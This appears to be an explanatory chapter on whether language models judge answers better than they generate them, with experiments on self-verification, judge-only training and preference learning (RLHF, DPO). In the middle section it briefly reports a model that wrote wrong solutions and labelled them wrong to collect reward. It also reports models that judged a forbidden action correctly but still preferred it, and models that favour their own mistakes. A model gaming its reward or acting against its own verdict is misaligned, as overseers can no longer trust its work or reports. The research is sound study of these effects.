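| Parameters (billions) | Trivia, accuracy | Trivia, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

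On trivia, checking raised no version's accuracy by as much as one point. On sudoku, it nearly tripled the largest version's accuracy but did not improve the others'.

Results from newer models complicate the finding about computation. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. As in the worked example, they subtracted the share of all answers that are right from the share of accepted answers that are right. Two families of models with extra training in reasoning, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, while older families gained more.

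Lu and colleagues think this is because the reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check would then have fewer mistakes left to find. If so, a small gap can mean that a model already uses its judgement while writing its answers. But the model families differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything. A gap can also shrink while a model improves. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on answers the models had worked out together. Average accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points on each set of maths problems, while the average gap narrowed by 26 to 40 percent.

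Gaps can also be small because models tend to accept their own mistakes. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models that solved more problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept those from other model families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. A model had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when it was its own, even after adjusting for how lenient some models were and how persuasive others' errors were. Harry Collins had the same trouble when he marked his own outdated answer about gravitational-wave detectors.

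### Why checking might be easier than finding

Jan Leike based his optimism about alignment partly on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip on a map of towns and roads that visits every town exactly once. Checking a proposed trip through 20 towns takes a minute, because you only have to confirm that every town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next. Finding such a trip is harder, since there are about 60 quadrillion possible round trips. Clever methods avoid trying most of them, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large map. Such a method would lead to a fast method for every problem in NP.

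Nobody has proved that no such method exists, so *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) overstates the case in calling finding a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems of this kind.

A proof of the conjecture would not settle what a particular model can do. The conjecture concerns the worst cases and how the work grows as problems get larger, and many individual maps are easy. It also covers only some kinds of checking. A proposed trip can be checked quickly, but there is no known quick way to check the claim that a map has no such trip. A quick method of checking also helps a model only if the model carries it out correctly.

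The argument from computational complexity, that an answer can be easier to check than to find, may predict little about language models. Checking a finished four-by-four sudoku only means looking for repeated numbers in the rows, columns and boxes, yet most of the models that Song and colleagues tested gained nothing from it. Many of the same models did gain from checking maths word problems, where checking that someone who earns $12 an hour made $10 in 50 minutes more or less means doing the sum again. Song and colleagues suspect the reason is that models see plenty of marked maths but few marked sudokus during pretraining, though they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* objects more generally that the complexity argument is irrelevant to the extent that a model is approximately retrieving text rather than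 computing an answer.

The argument does not apply to facts. Somebody checking that Canberra is the capital of Australia needs to know what the capital is, and there are no steps of reasoning to inspect. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics, logic and sudoku, and least with questions that depend on knowledge of the world or of a particular subject.

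Davidson and colleagues treat taste as a third case. People can recognise brilliant prose that they could never write, but there is no answer key to check their judgement, and they may need much of a good writer's sensibility to tell brilliant prose from prose that merely sounds impressive. Some of what people want from a well-behaved model, such as tact, seems closer to taste than to finding a route on a map.

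### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

Recognising a fact and stating it depend on the same knowledge, but models may learn to do one before the other. Davidson and colleagues tested this with 150 invented facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight models from four families only on statements, using ten rewordings of each fact. After each training pass, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was correct.

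All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could state them. With more training, their ability to state the facts usually caught up. Davidson and colleagues then trained the models further on about a thousand sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

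A third experiment changed the answer in every training sentence, as if doctors had discovered a different cure. The models switched to stating the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one.

This makes the early lead of verification less impressive. The models had read sentences connecting each answer with the disease, but none saying that the old answer was now wrong, so they may have judged answers largely by whether the pairing was familiar. After the update, the answers a model generated were a better guide to the current answer than the answers it accepted. The two tests also require different amounts of recall. A person who half remembers a name can often recognise it but not say it, because saying it requires every syllable. This difference may partly explain why the models learned to verify before they could generate, just as the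 apparent order in which students learn to trace and write programs depends on how hard the questions are.

Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in commercial models. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When judging scores, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the incorrect ones, which the researchers had supplied. If it rejected its own mistakes as reliably, filtering its answers would raise its accuracy from 50 to 87 percent. But it may reject fewer of them, because a model usually finds its own mistakes plausible.

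The models were also worse at rejecting the wrong song for a chart position if that song had held the position a week earlier or later. Davidson and colleagues see this as a sign of the same tendency to accept both old and new answers, although confusion about dates would have the same effect.

These results seem to conflict with the near-zero gaps that Song and colleagues found on trivia. A likely explanation is that the two groups measured different things. Davidson and colleagues showed the model the right answer and asked whether it was correct. Song and colleagues let the model choose only among answers it had written itself, so being able to recognise the right answer didn't help if the model never wrote it. Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that Song and colleagues' models had seen the facts often enough to state them as well as they could verify them, but that is hard to believe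 of models that got between 7 and 41 percent of the questions right.

It often doesn't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models about 1,700 questions on subjects such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and on 56 percent of the questions all the answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list whenever it was missing. They then scored each answer in several ways, including:

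- the probability that the model would write it
- the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether it was correct
- the verdict of a simple classifier that they had trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state

For each method, knowledge was measured as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The list contained two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent. Its writing probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, its "True" probabilities in five, and the classifier in all eight.

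Across all the questions, the "True" probabilities were more accurate than the writing probabilities for every model and subject, so these models could verify better than they could generate. The classifier beat the best of the other methods by an average of 40 percent, with a range from 14 percent for Llama 3 to 57 percent for Gemma 2.

On 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Luck probably explains some of these cases. If a model gives only five different wrong answers, a random ranking will put the right one first one time in six. The classifier also had help that the model lacked, because the researchers trained it on marked answers to other questions. As in the simulated workplace, a model may make little use of information that a classifier can find inside it.

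Using a good judge to select answers improved accuracy only slightly here. Choosing the answer the classifier scored highest out of 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, accuracy rose to 32.0 percent. The models therefore missed most of the possible improvement because they never generated the correct answers that the classifier would have chosen.

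### Correct answers that a model fails to recognise

On hard mathematics, by contrast, a model can write a correct solution and then fail to pick it. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a 2026 workshop paper, Jain tested two recent models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers, which makes them easy to mark. Each model wrote eight solutions to every problem and then tried to pick the best. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct solution for 47 problems (54.7 percent) but picked a correct one for only 36 (41.9 percent).

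Jain reports that the model's judgement still captured 36 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. If that improvement is measured from the accuracy of a typical single solution, that accuracy must have been about 35 percent, so the model's selection added about 7 points and missed another 13. Song and colleagues would count the 7 points as a positive gap. They compare the model's judgement with no selection, while Jain compares it with perfect selection, so the same model can look good on one measure and bad on the other.

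Jain also found that the stronger generator lost more correct solutions in this way, and concluded that the problem grows with ability. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and a model that writes more correct solutions has more of them to lose. A stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 points and a weaker one worsened it by 2.3 points, but with 86 problems, those changes represent only three problems and two problems respectively. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* reports a similar weakness in several models, which were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at generating an answer.

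Research on very simple sums suggests that a model can be able to work out an answer and still fail to use it when judging a solution. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short solutions to mark, such as one stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane therefore has 16 apples. All four models could do the addition perfectly. They could often spot a mistake that appeared only once, such as a sum of 16 followed by a conclusion of 13, but had great difficulty when the same wrong number appeared in both places. The smallest general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correctly marked both the faulty solution and its correct version in only 12 percent of cases.

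To find out why, Bertolazzi and colleagues traced which parts of the models affected the verdict. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. They found components in the middle layers that compare the digits in the sum with those in the conclusion. Replacing the activity of six of these components with activity recorded from a solution containing only one mistake changed the verdict. The models therefore relied on whether the two numbers matched, not on whether the sum was right. The correct result became readable only in later layers, after the comparison.

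Bertolazzi and colleagues then copied the internal state from a late layer back into an early one, so that the result of the addition was available in time for the comparison. This closed most of the gap in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and the model still caught most single mistakes. This is good evidence that the model had the knowledge, but too late in its processing to affect the verdict.

The models in this experiment had to give a one-word verdict immediately. A model that writes out the sum before judging puts the result in its text, where every layer can use it, so the problem may be much smaller in models that reason at length. Still, a shared representation is not enough if the part of the model that judges runs before the information is ready.

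### Do better writers make better judges?

Across models, skill at writing responses correlates closely with skill at judging them. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models on both skills. It ranked them as writers by how often GPT-4o preferred their responses to those of an older model, and as judges by how well they agreed with GPT-4o about which of two responses was better. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on a set of difficult, mostly technical requests and 0.84 on more open-ended requests.

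These figures describe fairly clear-cut cases, because Liu and colleagues left out comparisons where GPT-4o's judgment changed when the two responses appeared in the opposite order. Those made up more than half of the total. With them included, the correlations fell to 0.79 and 0.74. The correlations were also generally much lower when weaker models replaced GPT-4o as the standard.

GPT-4o's role in both rankings is a bigger problem. A model with similar preferences would write responses that GPT-4o rates highly and also agree with its verdicts, so it would rank highly in both without being especially good at either task. Liu and colleagues provide a better test by comparing 23 models' ability as judges with their positions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. The correlation was 0.86 when GPT-4o's verdicts were the answer key and 0.89 when Claude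 3.7 Sonnet's were. Because people rated the responses, preferences shared among models can't easily explain these correlations.

General ability can explain the correlation, however. The models ranged from 2 billion to 405 billion parameters, and large, well-trained models do most things better than small ones. As with the four invented language learners, the correlation is not evidence of transfer. Lu and colleagues also found that models which solve more problems tend to judge answers more accurately, but those models did not gain more from checking their own answers.

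A strong correlation across models can also exist when all of them judge poorly. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, such as summarising an article or continuing a conversation. On ten of them, at least one model wrote better responses than people but was worse at picking the right response from a list. GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the other options were obviously off topic, but did so only 19 percent of the time when they contained subtle errors.

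These results show that judging and writing were related differently in people than in the models, since people still judged well when the wrong options became harder to spot. The models' scores for judging and writing come from different tests, so they do not show that the models were worse at judging than at writing. The models are also now several generations old.

Liu and colleagues propose using their finding to test models cheaply, by scoring only their verdicts. But they warn that a developer could cheat by training a model as a judge, which might raise its score without improving its own responses. The correlation of 0.97 cannot show whether they are right, because none of the 15 models had training that targeted only its judging.

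## Training a language model only to judge

Researchers can test whether learning to judge improves a model's writing by rewarding the model only for its verdicts and then measuring what it writes. The test is similar to the one they used with Japanese learners of *r* and *l*. The training may not improve the model's writing, since a model can in principle verify good output without being able to generate it.

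The most direct test is in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026). The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems.

### How the training works

The model first solves problems. A simple program compares each final answer with a reference answer and labels the solution right or wrong. Training treats this ground-truth label as correct. The model then reads a problem and one of its own solutions, reasons in writing about whether the solution is right, and gives a verdict. It is rewarded when its verdict matches the label, but not for solving problems.

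The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would earn only 50 percent of the possible reward. Without this balance, a model that solves one problem in ten could earn 90 percent that way.

An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns the rewards into changes in the model. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm works out how much better or worse than the group each one did:

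advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / *SD*

*SD* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every word of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model judges one solution eight times and is right six times. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.58 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that solution. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities.

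GRPO reinforces the written reasoning along with the verdict, so judge-only training also teaches a model which lines of reasoning tend to end in correct verdicts.

### Judges that learned to solve

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Parameters (billions) | Rewarded only for judging | Rewarded only for solving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21.7 | 20.2 |
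| 3 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| 7 | 38.4 | 38.9 |

Models rewarded only for their verdicts solved problems about as well as models rewarded for their solutions. The differences are too small to say that either method is better.

Matching ordinary training is less impressive if that training helped little, and it may not have helped the smallest model much. On four of the six sets, the researchers also had each version of this model answer every problem 32 times and took its most common answer. The untrained version averaged 23.1 percent, the one trained to solve problems 23.4 and the one trained to judge answers 25.1. Training to solve added only 0.3 points, so matching it is not a demanding test, even though voting can hide some of the benefit of reinforcement learning, which often makes a model give its best answer more consistently without giving it better answers.

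The models trained to judge also used much less text to reach their answers. The researchers suspected that these models were catching their own mistakes as they made them, and tested this on 1,545 problems. They took the opening steps of solutions by the 7-billion-parameter version, had GPT-4.1 insert errors, and asked each model to continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered far more often than the untrained one, while the model trained to solve did only slightly better than the untrained one. This looks like improved monitoring, but a faulty solution supplied in the prompt closely resembles what the model had practised marking, and it may find mistakes harder to notice in the middle of its own reasoning.

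Training the models to solve problems generally did less to improve their judging. Those trained to solve were hardly better than before at marking a different model's solutions, and some were worse. The 7-billion-parameter version was an exception and did improve. For the smallest model, the researchers also combined the vote over 32 answers with the model's own verdicts on them. This lowered average accuracy from 23.4 to 22.6 percent for the version trained to solve, but raised it from 25.1 to 26.6 percent for the version trained to judge.

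In people, practice at doing a task seems to improve judging more than practice at judging improves doing, perhaps because doing the task includes practice at judging. Training a model to solve problems may not include that practice, since GRPO makes successful solutions more likely without requiring the model to predict which solutions will succeed.

### Smaller effects in other experiments

In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison and found that judge-only training helped much less than training to solve problems. They first taught each model to write critiques by imitating 1,339 examples from GPT-5. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts, for correct solutions or for both. The figures are average percent accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

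| Model | Before rewards | Judging only | Solving only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 14.3 | 20.1 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.3 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 |

All five models became better at solving problems when rewarded only for judging, but they gained 25 to 44 percent as much as when rewarded for solving. One likely reason this differs from the first experiment is that these models had more to learn. Training in solving improved them by 15 to 27 points, and some of that may have come from habits that models don't practise when judging, such as working through to a clearly stated answer.

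For judge-only training, Yang and colleagues also used different solutions, taken from a fixed collection written in advance. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model instead judged solutions it wrote during training, it performed well below the model trained with the fixed collection. It had begun to write wrong solutions and label them all wrong, which earned it the reward. Yang and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but there may be a simpler explanation, because nothing in this set-up directly rewards a solution for being wrong. Once most solutions are wrong, "wrong" is usually the right verdict, and no reward stops the model's problem-solving from getting worse. Under either explanation, training a model only to judge its own solutions can make it worse at solving problems.

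Rewarding both solving and judging worked better than rewarding solving alone, by 2 to 3 points in every model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models learn more slowly with the combined training, which also uses more computation. The extra computation could account for some of the benefit. *Learning to Self-Verify* gives a fairer comparison because each method gets 1,000 training steps. Alternating between solving and judging raised the average from 20.2 to 22.7 percent in the smallest model, from 28.5 to 29.4 in the middle one and from 38.9 to 40.3 in the largest.

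Training a model to judge solutions can also prepare it to learn to produce them. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a competitive programming model levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.33 when it was trained only to write programs. When it was trained to verify programs before being trained to write them, it reached about 0.38 with answers of similar length.

The effect also appears outside mathematics. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5 that can process images. Given a question about a picture and two answers, the model was rewarded for choosing the answer that a person or a GPT model had preferred. After 40,000 such comparisons, it was better at producing its own answers to questions about pictures, charts and videos. Its average on the 22 tests that did not involve judging rose from 53.4 to 56.4 (calculated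 from the individual scores). A second version, trained to answer 70,000 questions, scored 56.7, but its score for judging fell from 61.3 to 57.2.

### Learning from written critiques

In Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, the models did not receive rewards for their verdicts. They learned to imitate critiques by a stronger model. The researchers collected 50,000 questions, mostly mathematical, with solutions of doubtful quality, and had GPT-4o write a critique of each. The training adjusts a model to maximise

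log *P*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

where *x* is the question, *y* is the solution and *c* is GPT-4o's critique. In other words, the model learns to write what GPT-4o wrote about that solution. At test time it simply answers questions, without criticising anything.

For comparison, Wang, Yue and Chen trained other copies of each model to imitate solutions. They used three sets: the original solutions, solutions that GPT-4o had approved, and solutions that GPT-4o had written. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of mathematics problems.

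| Model (7 billion parameters) | Before | Best result from imitating solutions | Imitating critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

All three models learned more from the critiques than from the solutions. The critiques helped even though about a fifth of the 50 the researchers checked by hand contained mistakes, such as objecting to a correct step.

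A critique contains much more than a verdict, so this is not strictly judge-only training. A critique that explains why a step is wrong often shows how to do it properly, so the model may be learning mathematics from GPT-4o rather than learning to judge. Training on critiques still worked better than training on GPT-4o's own solutions to the same questions, which helps address this concern. The extra length of the critiques does not explain the advantage either. Qwen2.5-Math scored 55.2 when trained only on critiques about as long as the solutions, compared with 50.4 when trained to imitate GPT-4o's solutions.

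Yet imitating critiques did not have this effect with images. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained a model to imitate explanations written by a GPT model, average scores on general questions about pictures fell from 58.6 to about 57 or lower, although scores on visual reasoning rose slightly. Both improved only when they rewarded the model for its verdicts and let it find its own reasons.

### Did better judgement cause the improvement?

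Judge-only training gives the model information about the answers. If a solution ends in 42 and is labelled "right", then the answer is 42. This doesn't make the comparison with training in solving unfair, because that training reveals the same thing when it rewards an answer of 42. Remembering the answers also wouldn't help with new problems. But because the labels reveal the answers, the experiments can't show that judging is a source of skill independent of an answer key.

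A more serious difficulty is that judging mathematics often involves doing it. To check a solution, a model may work out the answer itself and compare the two, and GRPO then reinforces that working whenever the verdict is correct. Training the model to judge would then also be practice in solving. Peer review has the same problem, because students who write comments do part of the work of revising.

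An experiment by Yang and colleagues fits this explanation. Guessing gives the right verdict half the time, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards a lot of poor reasoning. They therefore also rewarded critiques that helped the model correct its solution. The model then got even better at solving problems, as one would expect if the useful part of judging is working out what the solution should have been. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rewarding a model for one-word verdicts with no written reasoning. If it still got better at solving problems, the cause would more likely be a representation of quality that the model uses both to judge and to produce solutions.

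Judge-only training may also owe part of its success to better-chosen problems. Researchers need both right and wrong solutions to each problem, so they have to leave out problems that the model never solves. The remaining problems are solvable and usually not very easy, so they suit any kind of training. When GRPO trains a model to solve problems, it can't learn from those the model never solves, but they still take up part of each training step. Training a model to solve exactly the same selection of problems would test whether the selection matters.

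### Rewards that should not work

Qwen models can also improve in mathematics when the rewards mean nothing. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems, MATH-500, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute that followed and describes three explanations:

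- The limit that the algorithm places on each update may favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well for these problems.
- The model may have seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 managed 3.8 percent.
- Strong models may be able to improve in this way whichever family they belong to.

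The dispute remains open, and contamination is not certain even for Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and test problems in the collection MATH-500 was drawn from are so similar.

If random rewards can do this, a rise in accuracy after judge-only training is weak evidence that the judging caused it. The model may already have had the ability, and almost any training might have brought it out. The comparison between judging and solving does not remove this doubt, because both kinds of training could benefit in the same way.

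The experiment with images included the best available control. Wang, Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same comparisons, but rewarded it only for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its average on the 22 tests rose from 53.4 to 54.0, compared with 56.4 for the model rewarded for correct verdicts. Most of the overall gain therefore depended on judging correctly. For reasoning about images and videos, however, the format reward alone produced almost half the gain.

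Results from other model families also help separate the effect of learning to judge from the effect of random rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama in Shao and colleagues' experiment, while judge-only training improved both Llama and Mistral by 5 to 6 points in Yang and colleagues'. DeepSeek-Math also improved with critiques. But random rewards can affect other families too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with random rewards on strings of random text, and in all three the outcome depended heavily on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the text. This suggests that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random rewards then sometimes strengthen.

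Testing on new problems is another safeguard, since a model can't have memorised a competition that took place after its release. The 2025 AIME took place after Qwen2.5's release, and the gains from random rewards mostly disappear on it. In *Learning to Self-Verify*, compared with training on solving alone, alternating between judging and solving raised the smallest model's accuracy on this competition from 0.8 to 4.2 percent. But it lowered the middle model's from 8.1 to 5.6 percent and the largest model's from 18.1 to 17.7 percent. The competition has only 30 problems, so these results can't show that judging is useless, but the average gain on the six sets comes mainly from older problems.

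Researchers could clear up much of this by adding a simple control, a model trained on the same solutions with the labels shuffled. Its rewards would not depend on whether its verdicts were correct. If the model trained on the true labels improved more than the control, the extra improvement would have to come from learning to judge correctly.

### Keeping a critic in the loop

When a model trained to judge helps another model produce better work, the result can be mistaken for transfer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to comment on computer programs, and rewarded it when a second model used the comments to correct its program. The critic's comments helped the second model write programs that passed more tests, and also helped models stronger than the one the critic had trained with. But the second model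 itself did not change, so its improvement depended on the critic's comments, and the experiment does not test whether the critic became better at writing programs.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that a model can keep some of the benefit of a critic after the critic is removed. In their loop, a generator writes a solution, a verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the generator tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

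The verifier, Qwen3-8B, learned from a copy of itself that could see a reference solution, which made mistakes much easier to find. The verifier learned to write the same comments without seeing the reference. On hard problems, this training raised the accuracy of the loop's final answers from 20.6 to 27.4 percent, with no change to the generator. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped very little. In peer review, too, writing comments seems to help more than giving ratings.

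Wu and Raghunathan then took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside the loop, leaving the verifier fixed. Afterwards they tested its first attempts without the verifier. Accuracy rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 percent on those that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts. The same amount of further ordinary training brought no improvement.

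However, the generator was rewarded for correct final answers, so this was not judge-only training. When the generator criticised its own work during training, first-attempt accuracy across both groups of problems rose from 23.7 to 29.8 percent. With the trained verifier it reached 31.2 percent, so about four fifths of the improvement came without special training in judging. Wu and Raghunathan attribute most of the improvement to the loop of repeated attempts and comments. A generator that almost never solves a problem at the first attempt has few successes to learn from, and the loop gives it more. Good first attempts are also rewarded directly, because the loop ends when the verifier accepts one.

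### From mathematics to conduct

These results are encouraging for the idea that teaching a model to recognise good behaviour will make it behave well, but mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because checking a solution uses many of the same steps as finding one. A model can recognise that an assistant should not email a customer's private records without doing much of the work needed to find an acceptable way to finish the task. If judge-only training succeeds because the model practises steps that judging and producing share, it should improve conduct less than it improves mathematics.

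Motive also matters more in conduct. In these experiments, nothing rewarded a model for giving an answer it had judged wrong. A model at work may gain from breaking a rule when that completes the task, and rewarding its verdicts doesn't remove that gain. In the simulated workplace, models that answered BLOCK but still preferred the forbidden action had already reached the right verdict, so they did not need to get better at judging.

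Much of good conduct also has no answer key, so the labels have to come from people or other models, whose mistakes may be systematic. Critique fine-tuning worked despite a fair number of mistakes, but the researchers could detect any harm by testing the model on problems with known answers. If a model learned mistaken standards of tact or honesty, a test marked by the same people who labelled its training data might not reveal it.

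Even training a model to solve problems does not carry over completely from mathematics to conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared rewards for verifiably correct answers with rewards from a model of human preferences. Rewarding correct answers improved reasoning, but its benefits for open-ended conversation levelled off far below those of the preference rewards. More hopefully, Wang, Yue and Chen found that learning from critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on a test of general conversation from 4.79 to 6.49 out of 10. But that model had never learned to follow instructions, and imitating solutions also raised its score, to between 5.2 and 5.4.

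A direct test of whether learning to judge actions changes how a model acts would reward the model only for its judgments, then give it tasks in which a forbidden action is the easiest way to succeed. Training a model to give ethical advice and then observing how it acts is closer to this test than any experiment with mathematics.

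## Preference learning: how a judge's verdicts change a policy

Developers of chat assistants mostly use preference learning instead of expecting a model to learn good behaviour by learning to judge it. Preference learning uses comparisons between pairs of responses to change what the model writes. The older method trains a separate model as the judge, while a newer one treats the policy's own probabilities as a judge.

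### A separate judge

The older method starts with a model, called the reference policy, that has already had supervised fine-tuning. It generates two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. Developers usually make the reward model from a copy of the language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for response *y* to prompt *x*.

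The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these scores with people's choices:

*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = σ(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

If two responses have the same score, people should prefer each one half the time. If *A* scores one point higher, they should prefer it 73 percent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

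loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is two points behind.

In the second stage, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, averaged over responses generated by π. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this movement. The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

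As in the backflip experiment, the judge and the producer are separate, so the method's success is not evidence of transfer. The policy may become a better judge as a side effect, but the training does not require it.

### The policy as its own judge

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to get rid of the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the second stage's objective. If reinforcement learning maximised it perfectly, the resulting policy would be

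π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two responses are possible. The reference policy writes *A* 10 percent of the time and *B* 90 percent, *A*'s reward is 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies *A*'s odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the best policy writes *A* 45 percent of the time and *B* 55 percent. If β were 1, it would write *A* only 12 percent of the time.

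Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

Nobody can calculate *Z*(*x*) for a real model, because that would mean adding up a term for every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy straight into the reward model's loss:

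loss = −log σ(β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

The quantity β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] is the model's implicit reward for a response. In the example it is 0.15 for *A* and −0.05 for *B*, which recovers the original difference of 0.2. Each training step raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and the change is larger when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. The policy doesn't have to generate responses during training, so DPO is much simpler than reinforcement learning and takes much less compute.

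DPO resembles judge-only training because its loss depends only on how well the model tells preferred responses from rejected ones. But the model's verdict consists of changes in how likely it is to write each response. DPO is therefore where one would most expect learning to judge to lead to producing, since the same probabilities determine both the verdict and what the model writes.

### Ranking a good response without being able to write it

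In the example with *A* and *B*, the trained policy's implicit reward correctly ranks *A* first, yet the policy still writes *B* more often. Training did not fail, since 45 percent is the best value for that β. The implicit reward measures how much more likely a response has become, and a response can become much more likely while remaining very rare.

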